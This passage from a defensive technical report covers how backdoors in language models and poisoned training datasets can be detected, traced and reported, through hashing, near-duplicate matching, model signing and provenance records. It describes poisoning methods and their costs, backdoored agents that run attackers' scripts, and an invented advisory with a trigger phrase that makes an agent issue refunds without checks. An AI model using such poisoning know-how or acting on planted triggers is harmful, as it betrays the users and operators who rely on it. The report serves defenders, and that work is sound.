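3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the class of functions can represent, and Θ hides a constant. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender will rarely lose. If it affects one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guess.

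The defender wins by training new models on small samples of the suspect model's outputs, then taking a vote of their outputs on the input being checked. The samples will rarely contain a trigger, so most of the new models won't learn the backdoor. This defense is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defense can work for every possible network. Networks produced by ordinary training may well be easier to defend.

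*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) instead restricts the attacker, who may install the backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data, as in most published backdoors for language models. Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. If training on m labeled examples produces a model that shows the payload on the right inputs, then watching for the payload predicts V, so the training procedure has learned V from m examples. A defender with m labeled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn V too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

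Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on one secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides' models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The proof concerns rules that carry over to new inputs, but the attackers' models partly memorized their training examples for the hard rule, with 82% to 87% accuracy, so an attacker might still have used some of those exact inputs.

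A defender's main difficulty is getting labeled triggers, since a team investigating an incident may have three rather than 10,000. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing trigger-inversion tool, which was given the payload. These examples worked as well as correctly labeled ones when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but most attempts failed when the trigger required ten strings together. Organizations hit by the same poisoned model therefore have a good reason to pool their triggered inputs, which together may be enough to train a filter that recognizes new ones.

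These results don't contradict one another, because they differ in how the backdoor gets into the model and what the defender has to do:

| Result | How the backdoor gets in | What the defender has | The defender's task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Direct change to the model | Queries only | Tell backdoored from clean | Infeasible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Tampered random numbers | All weights and training data | Tell backdoored from clean | Infeasible |
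| Choudhary and colleagues | Direct change to the weights | All weights and the original model | Tell backdoored from clean with added noise | Infeasible as layers widen |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Tampered random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | Tell backdoored from clean | Barely better than guessing |
| Christiano and colleagues | Any change that works for a random trigger | The model and one input | Decide whether the input is a trigger | Feasible for learnable classes, but not for circuits in general |
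| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | All weights and labeled triggers | Reconstruct the trigger rule | Feasible with as many examples as the attacker used |

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents its success at finding trigger words as an instance of Kaneko's argument. The match is only approximate, because Kaneko's defender starts with labeled triggers, which the weight method lacks. Someone who downloads a model usually can't tell whether its maker poisoned the data or edited the weights, so they don't know which row of the table applies.

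An operator can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over many slightly randomized copies of an input can cancel a small trigger, but an attacker who expects this can use a larger one. Further training is unreliable. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, it lowered the attack success rate on one network from 60.8% to 21.9% but left it at 99% or higher on two others. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that standard training has no effect on it. The owner of such a network would probably notice that training was changing nothing.

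### Finding a backdoor and checking one

Anyone who recovers a possible trigger can test it, so an efficient way to recover triggers would also be a way to detect backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* therefore concludes that recovery must be infeasible wherever detection is. But the proofs assume that only the attacker knows the secret. If an incident, a leak or a confession reveals it, checking a model for the backdoor can take very few queries. For Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, a receiver needs only two queries, one with an input of all zeros and one with z, to see whether the outputs nearly match. For a trigger phrase in a language model, ten varied prompts can be enough.

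A sender could sometimes prove a claim without revealing the secret. If an investigator obtained the secret key to a signature backdoor, each receiver could choose new inputs and ask the investigator for triggered versions. If the model misbehaved on all of them, the receiver would have convincing evidence, but still couldn't make more triggered inputs because the backdoor is non-replicable. Bogdanov and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs for their own backdoor, which would convince a receiver that the sender knows z without revealing it. They expect these proofs to be practical because the check is simple.

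The receiver of such a warning may scan the model and find nothing. That is the expected result for an undetectable backdoor, so it is no reason to dismiss the warning.

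## How can a poisoned dataset be identified?

Some backdoors enter a model through its training data, so an investigation may lead to a dataset as well as to a model file. A warning about the data can reach organizations before they train on it. It can also link models that different companies trained from scratch on the same poisoned text, a connection that a lineage test would miss because the models' weights are unrelated.

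| What the warning names | What the receiver checks | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset version | The version's identifier, or a hash of its files | Reordering, filtering or converting the data changes the hash |
| Individual records | A hash of each text or image | Any edit to a record changes its hash |
| Web addresses, with dates | Logs of what the receiver downloaded, and when | The receiver may have kept no such logs |
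| A contributor | The account, person or AI model that supplied the data | Accounts are easy to replace, and most of a contributor's data may be harmless |

Hashing each record works better than hashing the whole dataset, because a receiver who has shuffled the data and discarded half of it can still match the records that remain. The list of hashes is also small, at 8 KB for 250 records with a standard 32-byte hash.

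### When the content behind an address changes

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) points out that the content at an address can change after the dataset's makers have looked at it. Domain names expire, and whoever registers an expired one controls what later users download from it. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. In a simulation on their own machines, replacing 1,000 of some 400 million images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

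Wikipedia editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on archive copies that the site makes on a regular schedule. If a malicious edit is live when Wikipedia copies the article, it stays in that archive permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, not counting defenses such as blocking the attacker's accounts.

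A web address alone is a poor indicator because the content at that address can change. The live Wikipedia article may be clean while last month's archive contains poisoned text, and anyone who downloaded an image before its domain changed hands has the harmless original. A useful warning gives the address, the dates when it served the bad content, and a hash of that content if somebody kept a copy. For Wikipedia, it would name the article and the archive's date.

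Dataset makers can also publish a hash of every original image, so that users can reject any that have changed. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would have discarded 62% of the available images, mostly because websites had done things like resize or re-encode them. The researchers also looked for real attacks on the dataset by searching for visibly altered images, and found one suspicious domain, where a speculator was serving an advertisement.

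Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image is resized, would discard fewer harmless images, but an attacker can make a poisoned image that still matches. A list of hashes of known bad images also avoids discarding harmless ones, since it rejects only exact matches, but somebody has to find the bad images first.

Before this research, only two of the ten datasets came with hashes of their images, and most of the popular download scripts for those two ignored them. Six more datasets have since added hashes, and Carlini and colleagues gave the most widely used download tool an option to check them. But three large datasets released later in 2023 had no hashes.

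A hash also can't help if the content was already poisoned when the dataset's makers collected it. For general collections of web text, nobody has a trusted original to compare with.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as language models get larger. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

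The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning test, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

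Gibberish is about the simplest possible payload, however, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. *The 'Sure' Trap* describes earlier work in which poison did survive when it made up 0.01% to 0.1% of the data, but in a large dataset those rates amount to far more than 250 documents.

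In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that work by issuing commands. When the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, the agent with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest agent did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

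Here, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about half a million documents. When the researchers used 2,500 documents with the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents Souly and colleagues used, but the backdoor was much weaker. So 250 documents is not a general threshold. The number needed probably depends on the payload and on how much training follows.

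### Finding the records

In the 13-billion-parameter model's data, about one token in 620,000 was poisoned. If the ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset would contain about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the ordinary documents would raise about 155,000 false alarms and find at most 250 poisoned documents. With a list of the poisoned documents' hashes, a receiver could find unaltered copies of all 250 in one pass with almost no false alarms.

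To make that list, an investigator will usually have to start from a backdoored model and work backward. If the payload is known, the simplest method is to search the training data for it. In Mada's experiment with the Linux kernel, 802 of the 2,500 fine-tuning examples contained the harmless marker, so one text search would have found them all. Searching for the trigger would have been much less useful, because the trigger was the kernel itself and legitimate kernel fixes would match too. A search for the marker would have missed another 787 examples, which had similar bugs from other C projects but no marker, and which taught the models when not to act.

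Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned documents many subjects and styles, from changelogs to forum answers, and conclude that filters based on signatures would have little to match. That is true before anyone knows about the attack. Afterward, a search for the web address in the payload should find most of the documents, because they all have to teach the same command with that address in it. Some poisoned datasets will be harder to identify, because a method cited by Souly and colleagues teaches a model a secret response without ever including the secret prompt or response in the training data.

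Even a short list of records can show who was exposed. Suppose an investigator has identified ten of 250 poisoned documents, and a receiver trained on a random 30% of the dataset. The chance that the receiver has none of the ten is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028,

so there is a 97% chance of at least one match. The same list is nearly useless for cleaning the data. Someone who deleted those ten documents from the full dataset would still have 240.

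A backdoor can come from a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model that others can train further) as well as from poisoned training data. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft security post about coding agents, describes post-training attacks through both (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). Either can lead to an agent running an attacker's code. A warning needs to specify which one is poisoned, because a poisoned dataset endangers everyone who trains on it, whatever model they start from. If the source is a checkpoint, the receiver's own data may be clean, and the things to check are file hashes and lineage.

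### Matching near copies

Websites often republish text with small changes, such as a new date, which defeat an ordinary hash. Near-duplicate matching compares short runs of words instead. Take two sentences, "The backup job runs every night at two" and "The backup job runs every night at three". Each has six runs of three words, and they share five. Their similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of different runs in both sentences together:

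J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

MinHash is a standard way to estimate this number without exchanging the text. A hash function assigns a number to every run, and each side keeps only the smallest number for its sentence. The sides then repeat this with other hash functions. In this example the numbers are made up:

| Run of words | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
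| the backup job | Both | 52 | 73 | 9 | 47 |
| backup job runs | Both | 17 | 40 | 55 | 83 |
| job runs every | Both | 88 | 66 | 31 | 20 |
| runs every night | Both | 34 | 91 | 70 | 65 |
| every night at | Both | 61 | 25 | 84 | 36 |
| night at two | First only | 45 | 12 | 38 | 77 |
| night at three | Second only | 29 | 58 | 62 | 95 |
| Smallest number, first sentence | | 17 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| Smallest number, second sentence | | 17 | 25 | 9 | 20 |

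The smallest numbers match for three of the four hash functions, so the estimate is 0.75. The method works because the smallest number in each column is equally likely to belong to any of the seven runs, and the two sentences match only when that run is one of the five they share. With 128 hash functions, the typical error would be about 0.04. Each document's signature would take 512 bytes, so a warning could cover 250 documents in 128 KB.

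MinHash misses paraphrases. "Each day at 2 a.m. the system saves its data" means much the same as the first sentence but has no three-word run in common with it, so the similarity is zero. Software that compares meanings could catch the paraphrase, but would also flag harmless text on the same subject. MinHash can raise false alarms too, for instance on a news article that quotes the poisoned text.

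The signatures are safer to publish than the documents, although someone could recover a few phrases by guessing, as they could with a hashed trigger. Posting the full documents on the open web could spread the poison, since the next crawl might collect them as training data.

### Harmful data that looks innocent

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the original experiment. Researchers told a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Harmful behavior also passed through numbers this way.

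Gisler and colleagues repeated this with ordinary sentences. They told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second AI model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on the rest raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, compared with training on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference still rose by 18.1 points. A reviewer who read every one of those insults could still have missed that training on them would increase a preference for dolphins.

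Subliminal learning is unpredictable. For three of the five animals in the main experiment, the effect was small or not statistically significant. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new kinds of training task, despite filtering by fixed rules and an AI judge. But in one of those tasks, summarization, a preference for whales passed on almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not pass on at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites studies that found the effect brittle. The evidence for it is strongest when both models start out the same.

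These experiments passed on a constant preference, not a behavior that waits for a trigger, so they don't show that a backdoor can spread this way. But they suggest that a model trained by distillation may copy a payload it never sees if it and the original model were built from the same base model.

A warning probably couldn't list the responsible records either. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a behavior. In the best case, a preference for dogs in a Qwen model, the highest-ranked 10% of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset. Ranking whole records was less reliable, and with an Olmo model it hardly worked for two of the three animals. The influential tokens seem to be spread thinly over many records, so no single record contributes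 much. One method usually located these tokens better, but it needs comparison models with other preferences, and an investigator can't easily make those without knowing the attacker's aim.

A warning about data like this should name the dataset version and the model that generated it. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest tracking where data came from and testing the generating model directly. These steps depend on records that link datasets to models.

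### Does having held the data mean that my model is backdoored?

A company that downloaded a poisoned dataset does not necessarily have a backdoored model. It may never have used the dataset, or its filters may have removed the poisoned records before training. A developer who trained on a random 30% of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would have used about 75 of them, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. One who used 60% would have trained on about 150, and nobody tested a number between 100 and 250. Later training may also have weakened the backdoor.

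A dataset that matches nothing on the list may still be poisoned, because the list may be incomplete or the poison may have been reworded. Most organizations also start from a base model that somebody else trained, on data they have never seen.

A match is most useful for deciding which models to test first. If the warning includes the trigger, the receiver can test a model with it, but ten prompts may not be enough to reveal a backdoor that entered through pretraining. Hu and colleagues planted one such backdoor with 2,500 documents. To have a 95% chance of seeing its command at least once, a tester would need about 210 prompts, with 32 attempts at each.

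If the trigger is unknown, whether to retrain depends largely on the cost. Mada spent about $30 on computing for his fine-tunes. At that price, training a new adapter without the suspect dataset is easier than proving the old one is clean. Few organizations can afford to pretrain a large model again, so they would have to keep treating the model as suspect and, if it runs as an agent, check its commands before they execute.

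## What can signatures and provenance records show?

A company that receives a warning about a poisoned dataset needs to know which of its models were trained on it. The company usually can't work this out from the weights, so it depends on records made during training. A digital signature on a record shows who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, describes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim records how the model was made and from what, and a property claim reports something like a test score. Each claim is only as reliable as the person or company that signed it, so receivers first have to decide which signers to trust.

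### How to sign a model

A model usually consists of many files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a standard way to cover them all with one signature. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which recommends using it with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how the two work together:

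1. **Hash every file.** This includes small files such as settings as well as the weights.
2. **Build a manifest.** The software lists every file with its hash. It can also combine the hashes h₁, …, hₙ into a single root hash for the whole model, for example R = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ), where ‖ means joining them end to end.
3. **Establish an identity.** The developer, or the system that trained the model, logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model.
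4. **Sign the manifest.** The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
5. **Log the signature.** Sigstore records it in a transparency log, where a company can look for signatures that it never authorized. The log also lets receivers check the signature after the certificate has expired.
6. **Verify before use.** The receiver checks the signature and the signer's identity, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

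The receiver has to specify which identity it expects, because anyone can produce a valid signature under their own name. A stranger who takes over an abandoned name on Hugging Face could copy the original author's files, but couldn't sign a new model as that author.

The manifest also has to cover everything that affects the model's behavior. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers often sign the weights but leave templates and settings unsigned, which would let an attacker alter a chat template without invalidating the signature.

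### Who signs, and who checks?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication. CoSAI recommends also signing models at the end of training, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

IBM signs its Granite models under a company identity, although IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) names the AI company Cohere as another adopter. In a prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signs each model under the uploader's identity, verifies the signature and shows the result to users.

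Signature checking has lagged behind signing. NVIDIA's software for running its models automatically compares checksums (hashes used to detect changed files), but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate manual step. The user must find the exact model version, download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run another program.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found the same gap in KServe, a widely used platform for running models. KServe often downloads a model after the system's security checks have finished, so those checks don't cover the downloaded files. Kliukovkin proposes verifying models as they arrive. In his tests, hashing a model during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterward added up to 53%. Speed is therefore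 a poor reason to skip the check, at least if developers build it into the download.

Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said in a July 2026 interview (OpenSSF, *Signing the Future*) that model-sharing sites and the programs that load models still needed to adopt signing. He hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification. That would protect people who never check signatures themselves.

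### The quantized copy has a different signature, or none

A signature on a full-precision model doesn't cover its quantized copies. A volunteer who makes a quantized copy can sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if the volunteer were dishonest.

A stronger check is to repeat the quantization and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded everything needed for this check. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but no repository described the compiler and hardware settings, which can change the rounding.

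However, Liu and Tsai reproduced most of the quantized files they tried after supplying two settings that the publishers had left out. Of eight files from four repositories, they reproduced seven exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

If publishers quantized models with a common setting, a warning about a backdoored model could cover some quantized copies in advance. The sender would make the usual quantized versions and publish their hashes alongside the original's. The hashes would miss files made with a volunteer's own calibration data, since different data can produce different weights.

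Repeating the quantization can't show that the original model was safe. Egashira and colleagues designed models that misbehave only after conversion to GGUF, and these would pass the check because nobody tampered with the conversion.

### Records that name datasets and parent models

A provenance record links a model to what went into it. Many such records use the in-toto format. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as having a subject, identified by name and hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim. In a post to the model-signing project, ralphbean explains that a model's signature, build record and list of ingredients can all take this form.

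The build record usually follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for documenting how software was made. The list of ingredients is a bill of materials, for which the main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. They have different places for the facts that matter in an investigation:

| Format | Training datasets | Base model | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | `resolvedDependencies` | `resolvedDependencies` | `invocationId` |
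| CycloneDX | `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` | `pedigree.ancestors` | `formulation` |
| SPDX 3 with its AI profile | A `trainedOn` relationship | A `descendantOf` relationship | `informationAboutTraining`, which is free text |

A provenance record can have a field for datasets that nobody fills in. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing inputs, and OpenSSF is still working out how to apply it to models, which tend to have longer development chains than ordinary software. A dataset entry is also of little use without a version or a hash. Signing datasets can help too. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that authenticates both datasets and models, and OpenSSF plans to extend its signing standard to datasets.

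### From one poisoned dataset to three models

Suppose a warning says that version 3 of a public dataset called travel-chat contains a backdoor, and gives its hash. A hotel company has four signed records:

| Record | What it describes | Inputs it lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booking model, a fine-tune | A public base model and travel-chat version 3 |
| 2 | Service-mix, a dataset | travel-chat version 3 and the company's own support logs |
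| 3 | Complaints model, a fine-tune | The same base model and service-mix |
| 4 | Front-desk model, a merge | The booking model and a translation model |

The company searches for the dataset's hash and finds it in records 1 and 2. Record 1 leads to the booking model, and record 2 leads to service-mix. Service-mix also appears in record 3, so the complaints model is exposed too. Record 4 shows that the front-desk model contains the booking model's weights. The search has found two fine-tunes and one merged model, although only one of the three models' records lists travel-chat.

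If record 1 is missing, the company still finds the complaints model but misses the booking and front-desk models. Record 4 is intact and validly signed, but nothing connects the booking model to the poisoned data. A lineage test could confirm that the front-desk model descends from the booking model, but not that either is connected to travel-chat.

Search software should therefore distinguish "not exposed" from "unknown". If it marked all models without a dataset record, and their descendants, as unknown, the company would at least know to test the booking and front-desk models.

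Existing records can also disappear. OpenSSF has considered storing all of a model's attestations in a single file, one per line, and Maruseac acknowledged that somebody could delete a line. If each line has its own signature, the remaining lines would still verify. A signed list of the expected attestations would show that one was missing.

OpenSSF's program for this kind of search, GUAC, collects signed records and maps the links between them. In Maruseac's example, a company marks a dataset as too old and gets a list of every model it has to retrain. A talk at SciPy (2025) suggested using such records to find models and agents trained on a poisoned dataset. Both would be possible with complete records, which Maruseac thought were perhaps a few years away.

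Public records are currently far from complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a training dataset and 29.6% named a base model. Tracing the front-desk model requires both a dataset entry for one model and a parent entry for another. If these were independent, both would exist in only about 2% of such cases:

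0.071 × 0.296 ≈ 0.021.

The true share may be higher, since a developer who fills in one field is probably more likely to fill in others. But these entries are usually unsigned descriptions supplied by the uploader, who may have made a mistake or lied. Companies can keep better records of their own work, but those records normally stop at a base model whose developer hasn't disclosed its training data.

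### Miasma and the genuine signatures

A valid signature proves who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the backdoored model, and an attacker who controls the developer's build system can get a genuine signature for a malicious model.

The second problem occurred in ordinary software in June 2026, when a worm called Miasma affected JavaScript packages published by Red Hat. Those packages had SLSA records signed through Sigstore, the system OpenSSF recommends for AI models.

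Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says that attackers inserted malicious code into 32 packages using a GitHub account compromised through an infected code-editor extension. Microsoft's *Preinstall persistence inside Red Hat npm Miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026) confirms that the packages carried authentic provenance signatures because the attackers had published them through the legitimate build process. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) counted 96 malicious versions, all with valid provenance records.

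The signed records correctly showed where the packages came from. The package site, npm, had checked the repository and the build script's name but not the branch (the line of development), so a build from an unauthorized temporary branch passed. Boost Security's *Trusted publishing, untrusted branch* (2026) found that every supply-chain control in the path had passed in the same way.

Some accounts of the incident disagree about how the attackers got in. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* traces the campaign to a stolen credential that had been in criminals' logs for seven weeks, while Red Hat blames the infected extension. Red Hat investigated its own accounts and machines, so its explanation deserves more weight, though both may have played a part.

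Tenable also says that the worm defeated the highest tier of SLSA verification. That tier covers how well a build system protects its records from tampering, not whether anyone authorized the code, so the attackers didn't have to break that protection. The 73 items reported in The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* were source code repositories, so the number is not evidence that Microsoft's signature appeared on 73 malicious packages.

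Red Hat removed the malicious versions, revoked the compromised access tokens and closed the incident on June 17. It found no affected products. An attacker with similar access to an AI developer's systems could sign a backdoored checkpoint, and the checkpoint's provenance record might correctly describe a training run that nobody had authorized.

### A disowned record as an indicator

Provenance records did not stop Miasma, but they helped investigators identify its packages. SafeDep compared two consecutive versions of one package and found that the clean version came from the main branch, while the malicious one came from a temporary branch that no longer existed. Once a repository's owner says it never authorized a branch, the branch's name becomes an indicator of compromise. Anyone can then search for packages whose provenance records contain that name, without needing a hash for each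 package.

SafeDep listed six such branches in three repositories, which is much shorter than a list of 96 hashes. The list may be incomplete, because it shows two builds per repository while SafeDep describes three waves of malicious releases.

A training run could serve the same purpose for models. If a developer found that an intruder had interfered with a run, it could publish the run's identifier. Receivers would search their provenance records for that identifier, then follow the links to fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies. File hashes would miss most of these descendants, but the search would find every one connected to the run by an unbroken chain of records.

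A revoked key is a broader indicator. If somebody steals a company's long-lived signing key, the company can tell receivers to reject signatures made after the theft. The signing date has to come from a trusted log, because a thief could backdate a signature. Sigstore's certificates expire so quickly that there may be nothing left to revoke, so the company would instead name the compromised identity and the period when the attacker controlled it.

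| What the sender disowns | What receivers search for | Harmless models that may also match |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key | Signatures made with that key after the theft | Genuine releases signed before the company changed keys |
| An identity, for a certain period | Log entries under that identity during the period | Genuine releases from the same days |
| A training run | Records that name the run, and any descendants | Descendants that no longer have the backdoor |
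| A dataset version | Records that name the version or anything made from it | Models whose developers had filtered out the poison |

The warning should include an estimate of how many harmless releases will match it. Receivers have to check separately for disowned records, because a record's signature remains mathematically valid after the record is disowned. SafeDep notes that npm's signature check reported the malicious Red Hat packages as verified.

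### Could hardware or mathematics prove how a model was trained?

Ordinary provenance records depend on the developer's honesty and the security of its systems. Some processors can reduce that dependence by signing a statement of which program they ran and on which data. This could make it harder to leave a dataset out of a training record, the kind of omission that made the hotel company lose track of two models. The signed statement wouldn't reveal poison in a correctly named dataset, and a processor would also sign one for a training run that an intruder had started.

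The main working example is Atlas, a project at Intel. OpenSSF describes it as recording cryptographically verifiable metadata from dataset preparation through model use. In early 2026, OpenSSF reported that one new group was extending Atlas to work with signed models and that another, led by Intel and Purdue University, was studying model integrity on graphics processors. There seem to be no published figures for how much overhead such record-keeping would add to training a large language model.

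Sharif (2026) proposes a chain of attestations running from the training data to a single answer, with each attestation containing the hash of the previous one. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, so it describes how such a chain might look but is not evidence that anyone has built one at scale.

A proof of training data would let an outsider check the developer's claim. In the simplest version, the developer hands over the data, the code and saved checkpoints, and the verifier reruns randomly chosen parts of the training to check that each checkpoint leads to the next. This could take a lot of computation, because the rarer the tampering is, the more pieces a verifier has to examine, as Liu and Tsai's analysis of spot checks on quantized files shows.

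Suppose there are N segments of training, m of them involved tampering, and the verifier repeats k. The chance of missing all the tampering is roughly

(1 − k/N)ᵐ.

If an attacker tampered with ten of 1,000 training segments, a verifier would need to repeat 259 segments, or about 26% of the original training, to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the attacker tampered with only one, the verifier would need to repeat 950 for the same chance. Few developers could afford either check for a large model.

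The repeated segments may also fail to match exactly, because different computers round numbers differently. A verifier would then have to accept small differences, and an attacker could hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai measured this problem in quantization, a much simpler process than training. Scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for harmless variation between machines, and a targeted change could escape their statistical test.

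The policy researcher Banerjee suggests another use for trustworthy training records. If a developer knew that its copy of the training data was complete and unaltered, it could run all of it through the finished model and watch for bad behavior. A poisoned document that contained the trigger might expose both the trigger and the payload. Running a model on a text takes roughly a third of the computing needed to train on it, so checking a large model this way would still take a lot of computing. Banerjee adds that the developer might need to know what kind of behavior to look for. The check would also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data, and outsiders couldn't repeat it unless the developer gave them the data.

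## What would a complete warning contain, and who would carry it?

A warning about a backdoored model has to serve recipients with different needs. A developer who downloaded the exact file mostly wants to know whether to delete it. A company that hosts hundreds of altered copies needs a way to test them, which usually requires knowing the trigger. Nobody seems to have published a complete advisory for a backdoor learned into a language model's weights, so the example here, including every name and number, is invented.

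In the example, a security team finds a backdoor in Shopdesk, an adapter that turns a base model called Alder-8B into a customer-service agent for online shops. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds. If a customer's message contains a certain phrase, the agent issues the refund without looking up the order.

### An invented advisory

Anyone can read the public part of the advisory, but the restricted part goes only to companies that host many copies of the adapter or of models built with it.

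| Field | Public part | Restricted part |
|---|---|---|
| Affected file | Shopdesk version 1.2, a rank-16 adapter, with the SHA-256 hash of its weights file (3f9a…c21e) | A sample of its weight changes, for finding altered copies |
| Base model | Alder-8B version 2, with its hash; tests found no backdoor in it | Nothing further |
| Known descendants | A merged model, its 4-bit copy, and a merge with a translation model, each with its hash | Two private fine-tunes, which the sender names only to their host |
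| Trigger | A phrase in the customer's message, with a cryptographic commitment to it | "copper lantern", anywhere in the message; "copper lamp" works about half as often |
| Payload | A refund without an order lookup | Sample conversations |
| Confirmation test | Search the logs for refunds with no lookup before them | In a mock shop, make ten varied refund requests to an exact copy or forty to an altered one, with and without the phrase, at temperature 0. Five or more refunds without a lookup, only when the phrase is present, confirm the backdoor |
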